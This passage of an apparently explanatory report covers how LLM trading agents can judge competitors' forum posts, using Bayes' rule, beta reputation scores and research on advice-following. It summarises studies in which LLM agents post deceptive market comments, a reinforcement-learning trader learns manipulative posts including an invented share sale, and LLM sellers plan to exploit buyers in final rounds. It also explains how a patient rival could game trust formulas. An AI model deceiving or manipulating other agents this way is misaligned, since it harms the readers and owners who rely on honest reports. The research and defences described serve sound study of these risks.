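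By this measure, honesty rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Compared with the first round, the odds of a more deceptive comment were 49%, 43% and 39% lower in those rounds, but only 8% to 19% lower in rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so the agents seemed to become more honest once honesty could no longer hurt them.

Yet they also became more open in round 6 of nine-round markets, even though the trader whose turn it was would trade again. The first two traders didn't become more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to the third trader, so the pattern may come from that trader's position or from the round numbers in the prompt. In either case, the agents didn't work out when they could safely tell the truth. Calculating a poster's incentives helps a reader predict how it will behave, but LLM posters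 follow their incentives only loosely.

Information about earlier markets apparently made the agents' comments more deceptive, while instructions to think ahead made no clear difference. In a second January wave, Galanis told the agents what the first wave had found, including that comments hadn't affected accuracy, and the odds of a more deceptive comment were about 2.4 times as high. Because the two waves ran at different times, something else may have contributed. The odds were also 2.5 to 3.9 times as high in the three more difficult structures as in the easy one.

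The April models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. In the very hard structure, 10.4% of their markets were confidently wrong, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but two-thirds of the April markets ended near 0.5. These results are about prices, so they don't show whether stronger models post more honestly.

### A trader that learned to use its own posts

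An agent can learn to manipulate readers without being told to. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a trader that used reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned a reward. The reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Every 30 seconds or so, the trader chose how much to buy or sell and picked a number from −1 to 1. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned that number into a gloomy or enthusiastic post about the stock.

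A second agent read a sample of recent posts about once a minute, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd ran both agents in a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight stocks and one fund. When the trader could post, its average daily profit rose by about 50%, from $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. The agent that followed the posts lost another 14%.

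The 50% is a rough figure. Daily profits had a standard deviation above $1,000 for eight of the nine securities, and Byrd measured them on the same hour of trading the trader had learned from. The mood-following agent's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, compared with the trader's extra $270, so most of the gain must have come from the replayed orders, which couldn't adapt to the trader as real investors would. The mood-following agent also never learned to distrust the feed.

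Still, the trader had no concept of deception and did not know what its two numbers meant. Other agents could have caught the problem by asking what the trader earned when others believed it, but not by asking whether it intended to mislead them. The wording of its posts would not have helped either, since a poster that warns others about manipulation may be manipulating them itself. In one post, the trader accused others of a "pump and dump" (talking up a stock to sell it at the higher price) and described a sale of 10,000 shares that hadn't happened.

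### Whether LLM readers notice motives

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct tests. In the first test, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained. The second player had a harder image with the same answer, and then saw a number from the first player, either as advice or as an answer it had "spied" on. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also moved them less when the players competed than when the players shared a reward.

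A reader can reason more without becoming more careful. Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on the other player. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whereas people moved about 35%.

The second test used product recommendations from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a mathematical model from psychology, in which a speaker weighs the listener's reward *R*ₗ against its own reward *R*ₛ:

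$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda)R_S$$

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. In the kiosk example, a false warning is worth −40λ + 15(1 − λ) to the rival, which is positive if λ is below 0.27. A true warning is worth 260λ − 60(1 − λ), which is positive if λ is above 0.19. If the rival posts whenever the value is positive, it posts only false warnings below 0.19, only true ones above 0.27 and both kinds in between. A little goodwill is enough to make the warning believable, because a true warning saves the reader far more than it costs the rival.

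A listener that follows the psychological model estimates λ and the rewards, and uses them to infer how good the product probably is. Four large LLMs without special training for reasoning came close to the model's estimates, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. The correlations were about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did well when the recommendation was addressed to it (0.79) but ignored motives when it was advising a user (−0.14). An agent that trades for an owner could be in either position, depending on how its prompt describes the task.

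The third test was closer to a forum. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names and asked three of the models how good each product was. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". This raised the highest correlation to 0.31, still far below the results for simple scenarios. The models also did worse on long transcripts than on short ones.

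These correlations measure whether a model's opinion of a product fits its own view of the speaker's motives, not whether the opinion was right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The weaker results on realistic text are still a concern for forum readers, because posters rarely say what they earn from a post.

Models may also underrate hostile motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five LLMs about a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's character much as people did. But on a six-point scale, they rated self-interested motives 0.91 points lower than people did and the wish to harm someone 1.07 points lower.

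In November, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same tendency in Google's Gemma 4 12B and in four recent Claude models when the doctor reported the fraud (*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*). They also asked Gemma why an insurance employee had acted as he did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. Gemma mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

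Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to detect each motive in Gemma's internal activity. For hostile and selfish motives, the internal signal was about as weak as the ratings, so the ratings didn't seem to understate the model's suspicion. Telling a model to be more candid would therefore probably not help much, but giving it a reason for suspicion does. Ratings of self-interest also rose when the researchers made the doctor and the colleague rivals for a position, although the internal signal barely changed.

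A whistleblower is more sympathetic than a competitor, and nobody knows the true motives of a fictional doctor, so people may be too cynical in this case. The results show that models are more charitable than people, but not that the models are wrong. The jump after the grudge sentence also suggests that a hint of bad motives could make a model too suspicious.

The program that runs the kiosk agent should therefore keep the post short and put the relevant facts next to it. It should state that the rival sells to the same customers, would gain 15 from a false warning, and would lose 60 from a true one. For the joint order, it should state that the rival saves money only if the discount is real.

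## Turning a post into a change of belief

The kiosk agent put the chance that supplier S had stopped delivering at 5%, and then a rival posted that S had stopped. The agent has to combine the post with that 5%. It can't treat the post as 75% likely to be true just because about a quarter of competitors' factual claims are false. That figure is an average over many kinds of claims, most of them about more common things than a supplier's failure. Suppliers rarely fail, so posters have few chances to write a true warning and many to write a false one.

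Bayes' rule does this with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{failed}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{delivers}\mid\text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{failed})}{P(\text{delivers})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{failed})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{delivers})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the post is if its claim is true than if it is false. If the rival is equally likely to post the warning whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and the agent should stay at 5%, however detailed or alarming the post is.

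### Two kinds of poster

Suppose a share *h* of posters are honest. When S has failed, an honest poster notices and posts a warning with probability 0.5. When S still delivers, it posts one by mistake with probability 0.02. The other posters are self-interested and post the warning with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. These probabilities are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They give

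$$P(\text{warning}\mid\text{failed}) = 0.5h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.5$$

$$P(\text{warning}\mid\text{delivers}) = 0.02h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.5 - 0.48h$$

so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5-0.48h} = \frac{1}{1-0.96h}$$

If 80% of posters are honest, the ratio is 4.31. Multiplying the agent's starting odds of 5/95, or 0.053, by 4.31 gives odds of 0.227, which is a probability of 18.5%.

| Honest share | Likelihood ratio | Probability that S has failed | Average cost of staying with S | Cheaper choice |
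|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20.2 | 51% | 154 | Switch (40) |
| 0.80 | 4.3 | 18.5% | 55 | Switch (40) |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 6% | 18 | Stay |

Even when 99% of posters are honest, the warning is only about as likely to be true as false. Because S delivers 95% of the time, honest posters with a 2% error rate post about three mistaken warnings for every four true ones. When a second poster repeats the warning, the agent can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the posts are independent.

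### When the new figure justifies switching

If *p* is the probability that S has failed, staying with S costs 300*p* on average, while switching always costs 40. The agent should therefore switch if

$$p > \frac{40}{300} = 13.3\%$$

The cases with honest shares of 0.99 and 0.8 cross this threshold, but the case with 0.2 does not. At 18.5%, the agent should act on the warning and switch, even though it still thinks S is probably delivering.

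Weather forecasters face the same choice with storm warnings. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the condition under which acting on warnings costs less on average than never acting. If protection costs *C*, an unprotected event costs *L*, and the event happens with probability *p*₀, the condition is

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{C}{L-C}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

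Here *H* is the chance of a warning when the event happens and *F* is the chance of a warning when it doesn't, so *H*/*F* is the likelihood ratio. For the kiosk, the right-hand side is (40/260) × (95/5), or 2.92. The warning is worth acting on if more than about 69% of posters are honest.

This condition is harder to meet when the event is rarer. If S failed only 1% of the time, the honest share would have to exceed 97%. If S failed less than about 0.6% of the time, even a warning from a poster known to be honest wouldn't justify switching, because its likelihood ratio is only 25.

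False alarms also matter more than missed failures when failures are rare. For an agent that switches at every warning, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 0.38 to the average cost, while raising the share of failures that posters report by one point lowers it by only 0.13.

The 13.3% threshold applies only if the owner cares about average cost alone. In Stephenson's example of protection against freezing days, average losses were lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the risk of very large total losses was lowest at 23%. If a single loss of 300 would bankrupt a kiosk, the kiosk should likewise switch at a probability below 13.3%.

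### Which assumption moves the answer most

The next table starts from the case with 80% honest posters, where the answer was 18.5%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that S has failed, before the post | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| Chance that an honest poster reports a real failure | 0.5 | 12% | 29% |
| Share of self-interested posters | 0.2 | 28% | 11% |
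| Chance that a self-interested poster posts the warning | 0.5 | 26% | 13% |
| Chance that an honest poster warns by mistake | 0.02 | 20% | 17% |

In practice, the assumption that matters most is the share of posters who are honest. The starting probability has the largest effect here, but the agent can estimate it fairly well from S's past deliveries, and it may have little idea what the honest share is. Raising that share from 0.2 to 0.99 moves the answer from 6% to 51%. The effect is strongest near the top, where going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 14 percentage points, compared with less than two for going from 0.2 to 0.4.

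The model may still give this rival's warning too much weight, because the rival gains from a false warning and loses from a true one. Suppose that self-interested posters never post true warnings and post false ones with probability 0.5. If 80% of posters are honest, the probability that S has stopped delivering is 15% instead of 18.5%. If only 20% are honest, it falls to 1.3%, so the warning is evidence that S is still delivering. This happens whenever fewer than about 51% of posters are honest.

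The post also changes what the agent should think of the poster. In the original model with 80% honest posters, an honest poster writes a warning only 4.4% of the time, because S rarely fails, while a self-interested poster writes one 50% of the time. Once the warning appears, the chance that its poster is honest drops from 80% to 26%. An honest agent with surprising news will therefore look suspicious until someone confirms it.

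The base rates from the Arena emails can replace the invented probabilities, with some caution. If the claims behind those rates were about as likely to be true as false before anyone read them, a false rate of 25% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3, and 40% to a ratio of 1.5. These ratios raise a 5% prior to 13.6% and 7.3%. At a false rate of 25%, switching and staying cost almost the same, so a check with S is most valuable there. The kiosk agent had moved towards 40% because of the rival's incentives, and at that rate it shouldn't switch based on the post alone.

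### Whether LLMs update this way

LLMs can do this arithmetic if they have the inputs and can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented laboratory problem with eight possible answers, starting probabilities, the exact chance of each result and up to six test results. Models that had to answer without reasoning ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below the correct Bayesian value. With reasoning switched on, recent open models were nearly exact, and their errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

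A harder version required a simulation that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run, so it made up the output. Once it could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer. The kiosk calculation is far simpler, but an agent can still make a mistake, so it should use code for the final step.

Models also contradict themselves when they estimate related probabilities in separate conversations. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, this happened in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports that updates that start out roughly Bayesian get worse as a game goes on. The program should therefore store the 5% and the honest share as numbers rather than rely on the model to reproduce them each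 round.

Choosing the inputs is harder than combining them. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for numbers, such as the share of Americans who held a certain opinion in 1973, then told each model that a named news outlet had given a different figure. Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is now well behind the frontier, but the newer and larger models in the test were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

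The models had more information about the outlets' reliability than they used. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate an outlet first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with its measured reliability, and the changes in their answers followed reliability somewhat more closely (0.09). Telling the models to combine old and new evidence in proportion to reliability, as Bayes' rule would, also made their answers depend more on the source. But they changed their answers too much and more often abandoned correct ones, so this instruction is evidently no substitute for giving a model a likelihood ratio.

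Describing a source's credibility in the prompt has a stronger effect than naming the source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models accepted the same false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when the user stated it as a belief. Honest labels are therefore useful, but dishonest posters also have a reason to call themselves experts, so the label should come from the reader's own program.

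An agent also needs a reliability estimate for each competitor, not only an average honesty rate for the whole forum. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares ways of handling contradictory reports about a changing fact. When every source had the same assumed reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1, below the 73.5 for believing the latest report. When the assumed reliability matched each source's true reliability, Bayesian updating scored 100, against 74.3 for the latest report. The researchers also built a component that estimates reliability from wording, with "maybe" lowering the estimate and "confirmed" raising it. On a competitive forum, this component would give more weight to false posts that sound confident.

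### Six models under good and bad advice

Many posts recommend an action instead of reporting a fact, and models often follow such recommendations against their own judgement. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, which they revised in October, tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 on three tasks:

- In web navigation, the model followed links to find a safe demo of a video game and had to avoid pages with viruses and scams.
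- In online commerce, it picked the best of several second-hand listings, some of them suspiciously cheap.
- In code merging, it chose which of several proposed changes to add to a program, where the wrong choice would create a security hole.

Each model worked without advice, with good advice, and with bad advice. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and wrote a sentence or two arguing for or against it. Robinson and colleagues told the model only that the advice was another player's opinion. In a separate step, they asked each model to rate every recommended action from −1 (harmful) to +1 (successful) without seeing the adviser's argument.

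| Task | Success alone | With bad advice | With good advice | Value of badly advised action | Value of well-advised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% | −0.32 | +0.92 |
| Online commerce | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% | −0.48 | +0.65 |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% | −0.47 | +0.54 |

Bad advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, about twice the 19.9 points that good advice added. Every model did much worse with bad advice, with success rates ranging from 23.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.3 points from good advice but lost 41.7 from bad advice, and it failed every web navigation problem when the adviser was malicious.

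On average, the models could tell a bad recommendation from a good one when they judged the action alone, but they followed the bad one anyway when it came with an argument. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are naively trusting, possibly because their training rewards them for satisfying requests. Another explanation is that the models reasonably assumed good faith because nothing in the prompt suggested a conflict of interest. An agent reading the forum knows that the posts come from competitors, so arguments might mislead it less.

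The first version of the paper, from February, tested five older models on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck. Skill at the game didn't guarantee that a model would notice bad advice. The models used more reasoning tokens on malicious advice, even when they went on to follow it. An owner therefore can't assume that a more capable agent, or one that thinks longer about a post, is harder to mislead.

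### Judging the advice without the argument

Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, a program around the model that keeps the adviser's argument away from the decision. It makes three separate calls to the model and then combines the answers:

1. The first call reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action.
2. The second call sees this action but not the argument, and gives it a value *v* between −1 and 1.
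3. The third call sees neither the advice nor the value, and chooses an action independently.
4. The program updates its trust in the adviser, λ, and compares it with τ, a fixed estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own.

To update λ, the program treats *v* as evidence about the adviser's intentions. The probability of this evidence is (1 + *v*)/2 if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − *v*)/2 if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives

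$$P = \frac{\frac{1+v}{2}\,\lambda}{\frac{1+v}{2}\,\lambda + \frac{1-v}{2}\,(1-\lambda)}$$

The program moves only part of the way from λ to *P*, with a step size α:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P-\lambda)$$

Finally, it gives the model's own choice a weight of τ and the recommended action a weight of λ, and takes the action with the larger total. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ.

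Suppose λ starts at 0.5, α is 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A bad suggestion with a value of −0.6 gives likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8, so *P* is 0.2. Trust falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41, and the agent keeps its own choice. If the adviser instead makes good suggestions with a value of +0.6, trust rises to 0.59 after the first, 0.67 after the second and 0.73 after the third. This exceeds τ, so the agent follows the third suggestion. An adviser that began with the bad suggestion would need four good ones to raise trust above τ.

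The same formulas can lead an agent to follow advice it has just judged harmful. After five good suggestions, trust stands at 0.83. A bad suggestion with a value of −0.6 lowers it only to 0.75, which is still high enough for the agent to follow the suggestion. A patient rival could exploit this by first giving useful tips on small matters. The program could prevent this by refusing any recommended action with a negative value, whatever the adviser's record.

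### The harness and a simple warning

For comparison, Robinson and colleagues added a warning to the ordinary prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and told the model to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. For the harness, they set α to 0.5, started λ at 0.5 and set τ to each model's success rate without advice.

| Method | Success with bad advice | Change | Success with good advice | Change |
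|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.6% | | 91.1% | |
| Warning prompt | 48.7% | +18.1 points | 75.6% | −15.6 points |
| Harness | 66.9% | +36.4 points | 73.9% | −17.2 points |

The harness gave twice as much protection as the warning, with about the same loss of good advice. The warning's effect also varied, adding 28.3 points in online commerce but only 0.8 in code merging, and Grok 4.5 did slightly worse with it. However, the harness used more tokens per action.

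With the harness, models succeeded 67% of the time under bad advice and 74% under good advice, compared with 71% for models that received no advice. The harness therefore removes most of the effect of advice, good or bad. If an agent could ignore the adviser, the harness would be worth using only if at least 61% of the advice were good. Above about 68%, the agent would do better with no defence. The warning prompt is never the best of the four options. These thresholds are rough because they come from averages over a few tasks, but they show that an agent needs to estimate how honest its forum is before it chooses a defence.

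The harness also depends on a sensible τ, because an agent that underestimates its own competence follows almost anyone. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for every model, success under bad advice fell to 1.4%. This happened because, under the formulas, even a suggestion with the worst possible value, −1, lowers trust only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above 0.2. With τ at 0.5, success was 53.1% under bad advice and 75.6% under good advice.

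The evidence covers only four problems in web navigation and ten in each of the other tasks. The difference between the harness and the warning is too large to be chance on these problems, but other tasks could give a different result. In an additional test on ten Sokoban puzzles, the warning beat the harness when the advice was bad. The models were worse at recognising harmful moves in those puzzles, and the harness depends on the accuracy of the values it receives.

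This makes the harness less useful for the post about supplier S. If the kiosk agent valued a switch without seeing the post, it would still put the chance of failure at 5% and judge the switch a waste of money. The harness would then lower its trust in the rival even if the warning were true, because it hides the news that justifies the switch. For a factual report, the program should pass on the claim without the rival's arguments and compute the new probability from the likelihood ratio. The harness is better suited to recommendations that the agent can judge from what it already knows, such as a tip to buy a product whose price and past sales it can see.

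## Keeping a record of each poster's accuracy

The kiosk agent can judge each competitor separately by recording which of that competitor's past claims proved true and combining the results into a single reputation score.

### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple formula for online marketplaces. If *r* of a poster's claims proved right and *s* proved wrong,

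$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A poster's score is its number of correct claims plus one, divided by its total number of claims plus two. A poster with eight correct claims and two wrong ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. A poster without a record scores 0.5, and one correct claim raises this only to 0.67. The score is the average of a beta distribution, which shows how probable each possible rate of accuracy is given the poster's record.

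The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. After eight right and two wrong, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.12, so the poster's real accuracy could easily be 0.65 or 0.85. After 80 right and 20 wrong, the score is 0.79 and the standard deviation is only 0.04. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore treats the level of a reputation and the depth of the record as separate quantities. The agent should store *r* and *s*, not just the score.

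A score of 0.75 corresponds to a false rate of 25%, which gave a likelihood ratio of 3 and a 13.6% chance that supplier S has failed. This conversion assumes the claims were in real doubt. A poster that announces every day that S will deliver would be right 19 times in 20 and score 0.91 without knowing anything, so the agent should record only claims it had real doubts about.

Posters also change, for example when an owner replaces the model behind an account. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor δ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the old totals before each new result:

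$$r_{\text{new}} = \delta\, r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{latest}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \delta\, s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{latest}}$$

Suppose a poster makes 25 true claims and then only false ones. Without forgetting, its score first drops below 0.5 at the 26th false claim. With δ at 0.9, it falls below 0.5 at the seventh. But forgetting at this rate also limits the record to the equivalent of ten claims, so even a poster that is always right can't score above 0.92.

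Forgetting also reduces the weight of old lies. With δ at 0.9, a lie counts for only 0.12 of a claim after 20 more posts. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for teams of LLM agents, gives each confirmed bad act much more weight than a good one, so trust falls sharply and recovers slowly. On a market forum, this would also harshly punish honest mistakes, which seemed common in the Arena emails.

### Claims that settle late, partly or never

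If a rival posts that S will raise its prices next quarter, the agent can't score the claim for months. Jøsang and Ismail allow *r* and *s* to be fractions whose sum is the weight of the result, so the agent can record an open claim with both set to zero. Once the outcome is known, the agent should give the result the weight it would now have if it had been recorded when the claim was posted, because it shows how the poster behaved at that time. If ten other results have come in since the post and δ is 0.9, that weight is 0.35.

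The agent can also use fractions for half-truths and doubtful cases. If S missed Monday's delivery but came on Tuesday, a post that S had stopped delivering might count as half right and half wrong. If the agent is 80% sure that a claim was false, it can add 0.2 to *r* and 0.8 to *s*.

Claims that never settle are a bigger problem, because a dishonest poster can lie only about things nobody can check. A poster with five true claims and 20 unsettled ones scores 0.86, but it would score 0.22 if all 20 had been settled as false. The agent should record the number of unsettled claims next to the score and rely on the score only for the kinds of claim that get settled.

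The agent's decisions also affect what it learns. If it leaves S after a warning, it may never find out whether S kept delivering, and then it can't record a false warning as false.

### A good record followed by one large lie

Suppose a poster makes 20 true claims, each with a stake of 1, meaning the reader would have lost 1 by acting on it if it had been false. The poster then tells a lie that costs the reader 50. The lie lowers the poster's score from 21/22, or 0.95, to 21/23, or 0.91. The poster remains highly credible, although the lie cost the reader more than all the earlier claims together had put at risk.

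Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to results from more valuable transactions. If each claim counts in proportion to its stake, *r* is 20 and *s* is 50, and the score after the lie is 21/72, or 0.29. The score now approximates the share of the money at risk that depended on true claims. It no longer estimates how often the poster is right, which was 20 times out of 21, but it is more useful when the next claim also puts a lot of money at risk.

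This weighting does not prevent the first loss, because the score is still 0.95 before the lie. The agent can do better by dividing each past stake by the stake of its current decision. For a decision worth 50, the 20 truths with a stake of 1 count as 0.4 of a claim, and the score is 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. To reach 0.95, the poster would need 1,000 truths with a stake of 1 or 20 with a stake of 50.

The kiosk agent would lose 40 by switching suppliers unnecessarily. If the rival's eight right and two wrong claims had a stake of 4 each, a tenth of that loss, each counts as a tenth of a claim. The totals become 0.8 right and 0.2 wrong, and the rival's score falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the chance that S has failed falls from 13.6% to 7.3%, which is too low to justify switching. The agent can also keep separate records for separate subjects, as *AgentReputation*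 (2026) proposes for software agents, because a poster's accuracy about snack prices is weak evidence of its accuracy about supplier failures.

People used good records to cheat others long before LLM agents existed. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

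LLM sellers form similar plans without being told to. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where buyers had only reputation to protect them, every seller planned to exploit the final rounds. About 43% showed signs of exploiting the opening rounds, before feedback had built up. These figures come from probing the sellers' intentions and don't measure how often they cheated.

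A better reputation can even make cheating more attractive. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent with a good record handles business worth *v*. It can earn a fee *f* on each unit honestly, or take a share θ of the whole and pay a cost κ to start again. Leaving out deposits and the cost of good work, its immediate gain from cheating is

$$(\theta - f)\,v - \kappa$$

With θ at 0.5, *f* at 0.1 and κ at 20, an agent handling *v* = 40 would lose 4 by cheating, while one handling *v* = 100 would gain 20. An agent that cheats would also give up the future income its record could have earned, and this loss also grows with reputation. For a poster, *v* depends on how much money readers move based on its posts.

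### Starting again under a new name

A liar with a score of 0.29 can open a new account and start at 0.5. The harsher the penalty for a lie, the more the liar gains by switching accounts. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and public feedback but doesn't tie the identifier to a verified owner. An owner can also run several accounts at once and lie from only one, so the others keep their scores.

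*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much this harms honest participants. In its game, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. A share *d* of the players leaves after every round, and newcomers replace them.

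If names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players cheat them often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{d}{2-d}$$

This is 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Under one gentler rule, players would distrust newcomers only after somebody had cheated in the previous round. But in a large group somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round, so players would still distrust newcomers nearly all the time.

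A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader ignores its claims. The reader can make newcomers wait longer by replacing the 1 in the numerator with 0.4, which lowers the starting score to 0.2. The liar at 0.29 then has nothing to gain from a new account. But an honest newcomer needs five true claims instead of two to reach 0.75, and the reader may miss a real warning in the meantime.

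An LLM can write five trivial but true posts in a minute, so this wait deters liars only if the reader also considers how much was at stake in each post. Newer systems haven't solved the problem of judging newcomers either. In *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for agent marketplaces, a new seller has no rating until another buyer has tried it. *AgentReputation* lists newcomers among its open problems.

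Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives that the market would have to run. An entry fee lets readers trust newcomers but shuts out participants who can't afford it. An intermediary could give each participant one name per forum that can't be replaced. Encryption would keep even the intermediary from knowing which name belongs to whom.

### Learning whom to trust from past answers

A score needs a program to count results, but an LLM can also read a poster's history and judge it directly. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models use such a history when given it with a new question. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on maths problems with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. In the test, they swapped the peers' roles for the final question. Accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model had mostly judged the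 peers' arguments rather than who had been right before.

Their method, Epistemic Context Learning, therefore separates the two tasks:

1. The model sees only the past questions and the peers' answers, and names the most trustworthy peer. It can't see the new question.
2. The model sees this verdict, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history, and gives its own answer.

Zhou and colleagues added reinforcement learning for the smaller models, rewarding them for naming the reliable peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. Larger models used the two steps without extra training.

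The harder tests had four peers and five past rounds, in which one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. The table shows the share of 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, that the model answered correctly when it saw the peers' answers but not their arguments. In the last column, the trusted peer answers the new question wrongly and a formerly unreliable peer answers it correctly.

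| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With the method | When the trusted peer turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The method helped all four models while the reliable peer stayed reliable. With it, the small Qwen 3-4B even did better than Qwen 3-30B without history, which scored 75.6%. But when the trusted peer became unreliable, every model in the table did worse than it would have done alone. Gemini 3 Flash, which had gained the most from the method, also lost the most from this change. Its accuracy on 40 harder science questions from a test called GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0%.

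Zhou and colleagues warn about this risk and suggest a partial remedy, in which the model also works out its own answer and uses it in the second step. When they tried this on the science questions with all four peers wrong, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 45.0% to 65.0%. Gemini still did better with no history at all (72.5%). These gaps are large, though with so few questions, differences of a few points would mean little.

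The peers were also easier to judge than real posters. A peer that is right five times out of five is easy to tell apart from three that are never right, but competitors on a forum are more likely to have smaller differences in accuracy. Nothing was at stake in any of the past answers, so the model couldn't learn to be more careful when the stakes were higher.

### Weights from a warm-up test

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, instead give each agent a numerical weight that limits its influence. They start from a model of how opinions spread in groups of people, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An agent with initial belief *s*ᵢ and current belief *b*ᵢ updates to

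$$b_i^{\text{new}} = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\left[\alpha b_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j\right]$$

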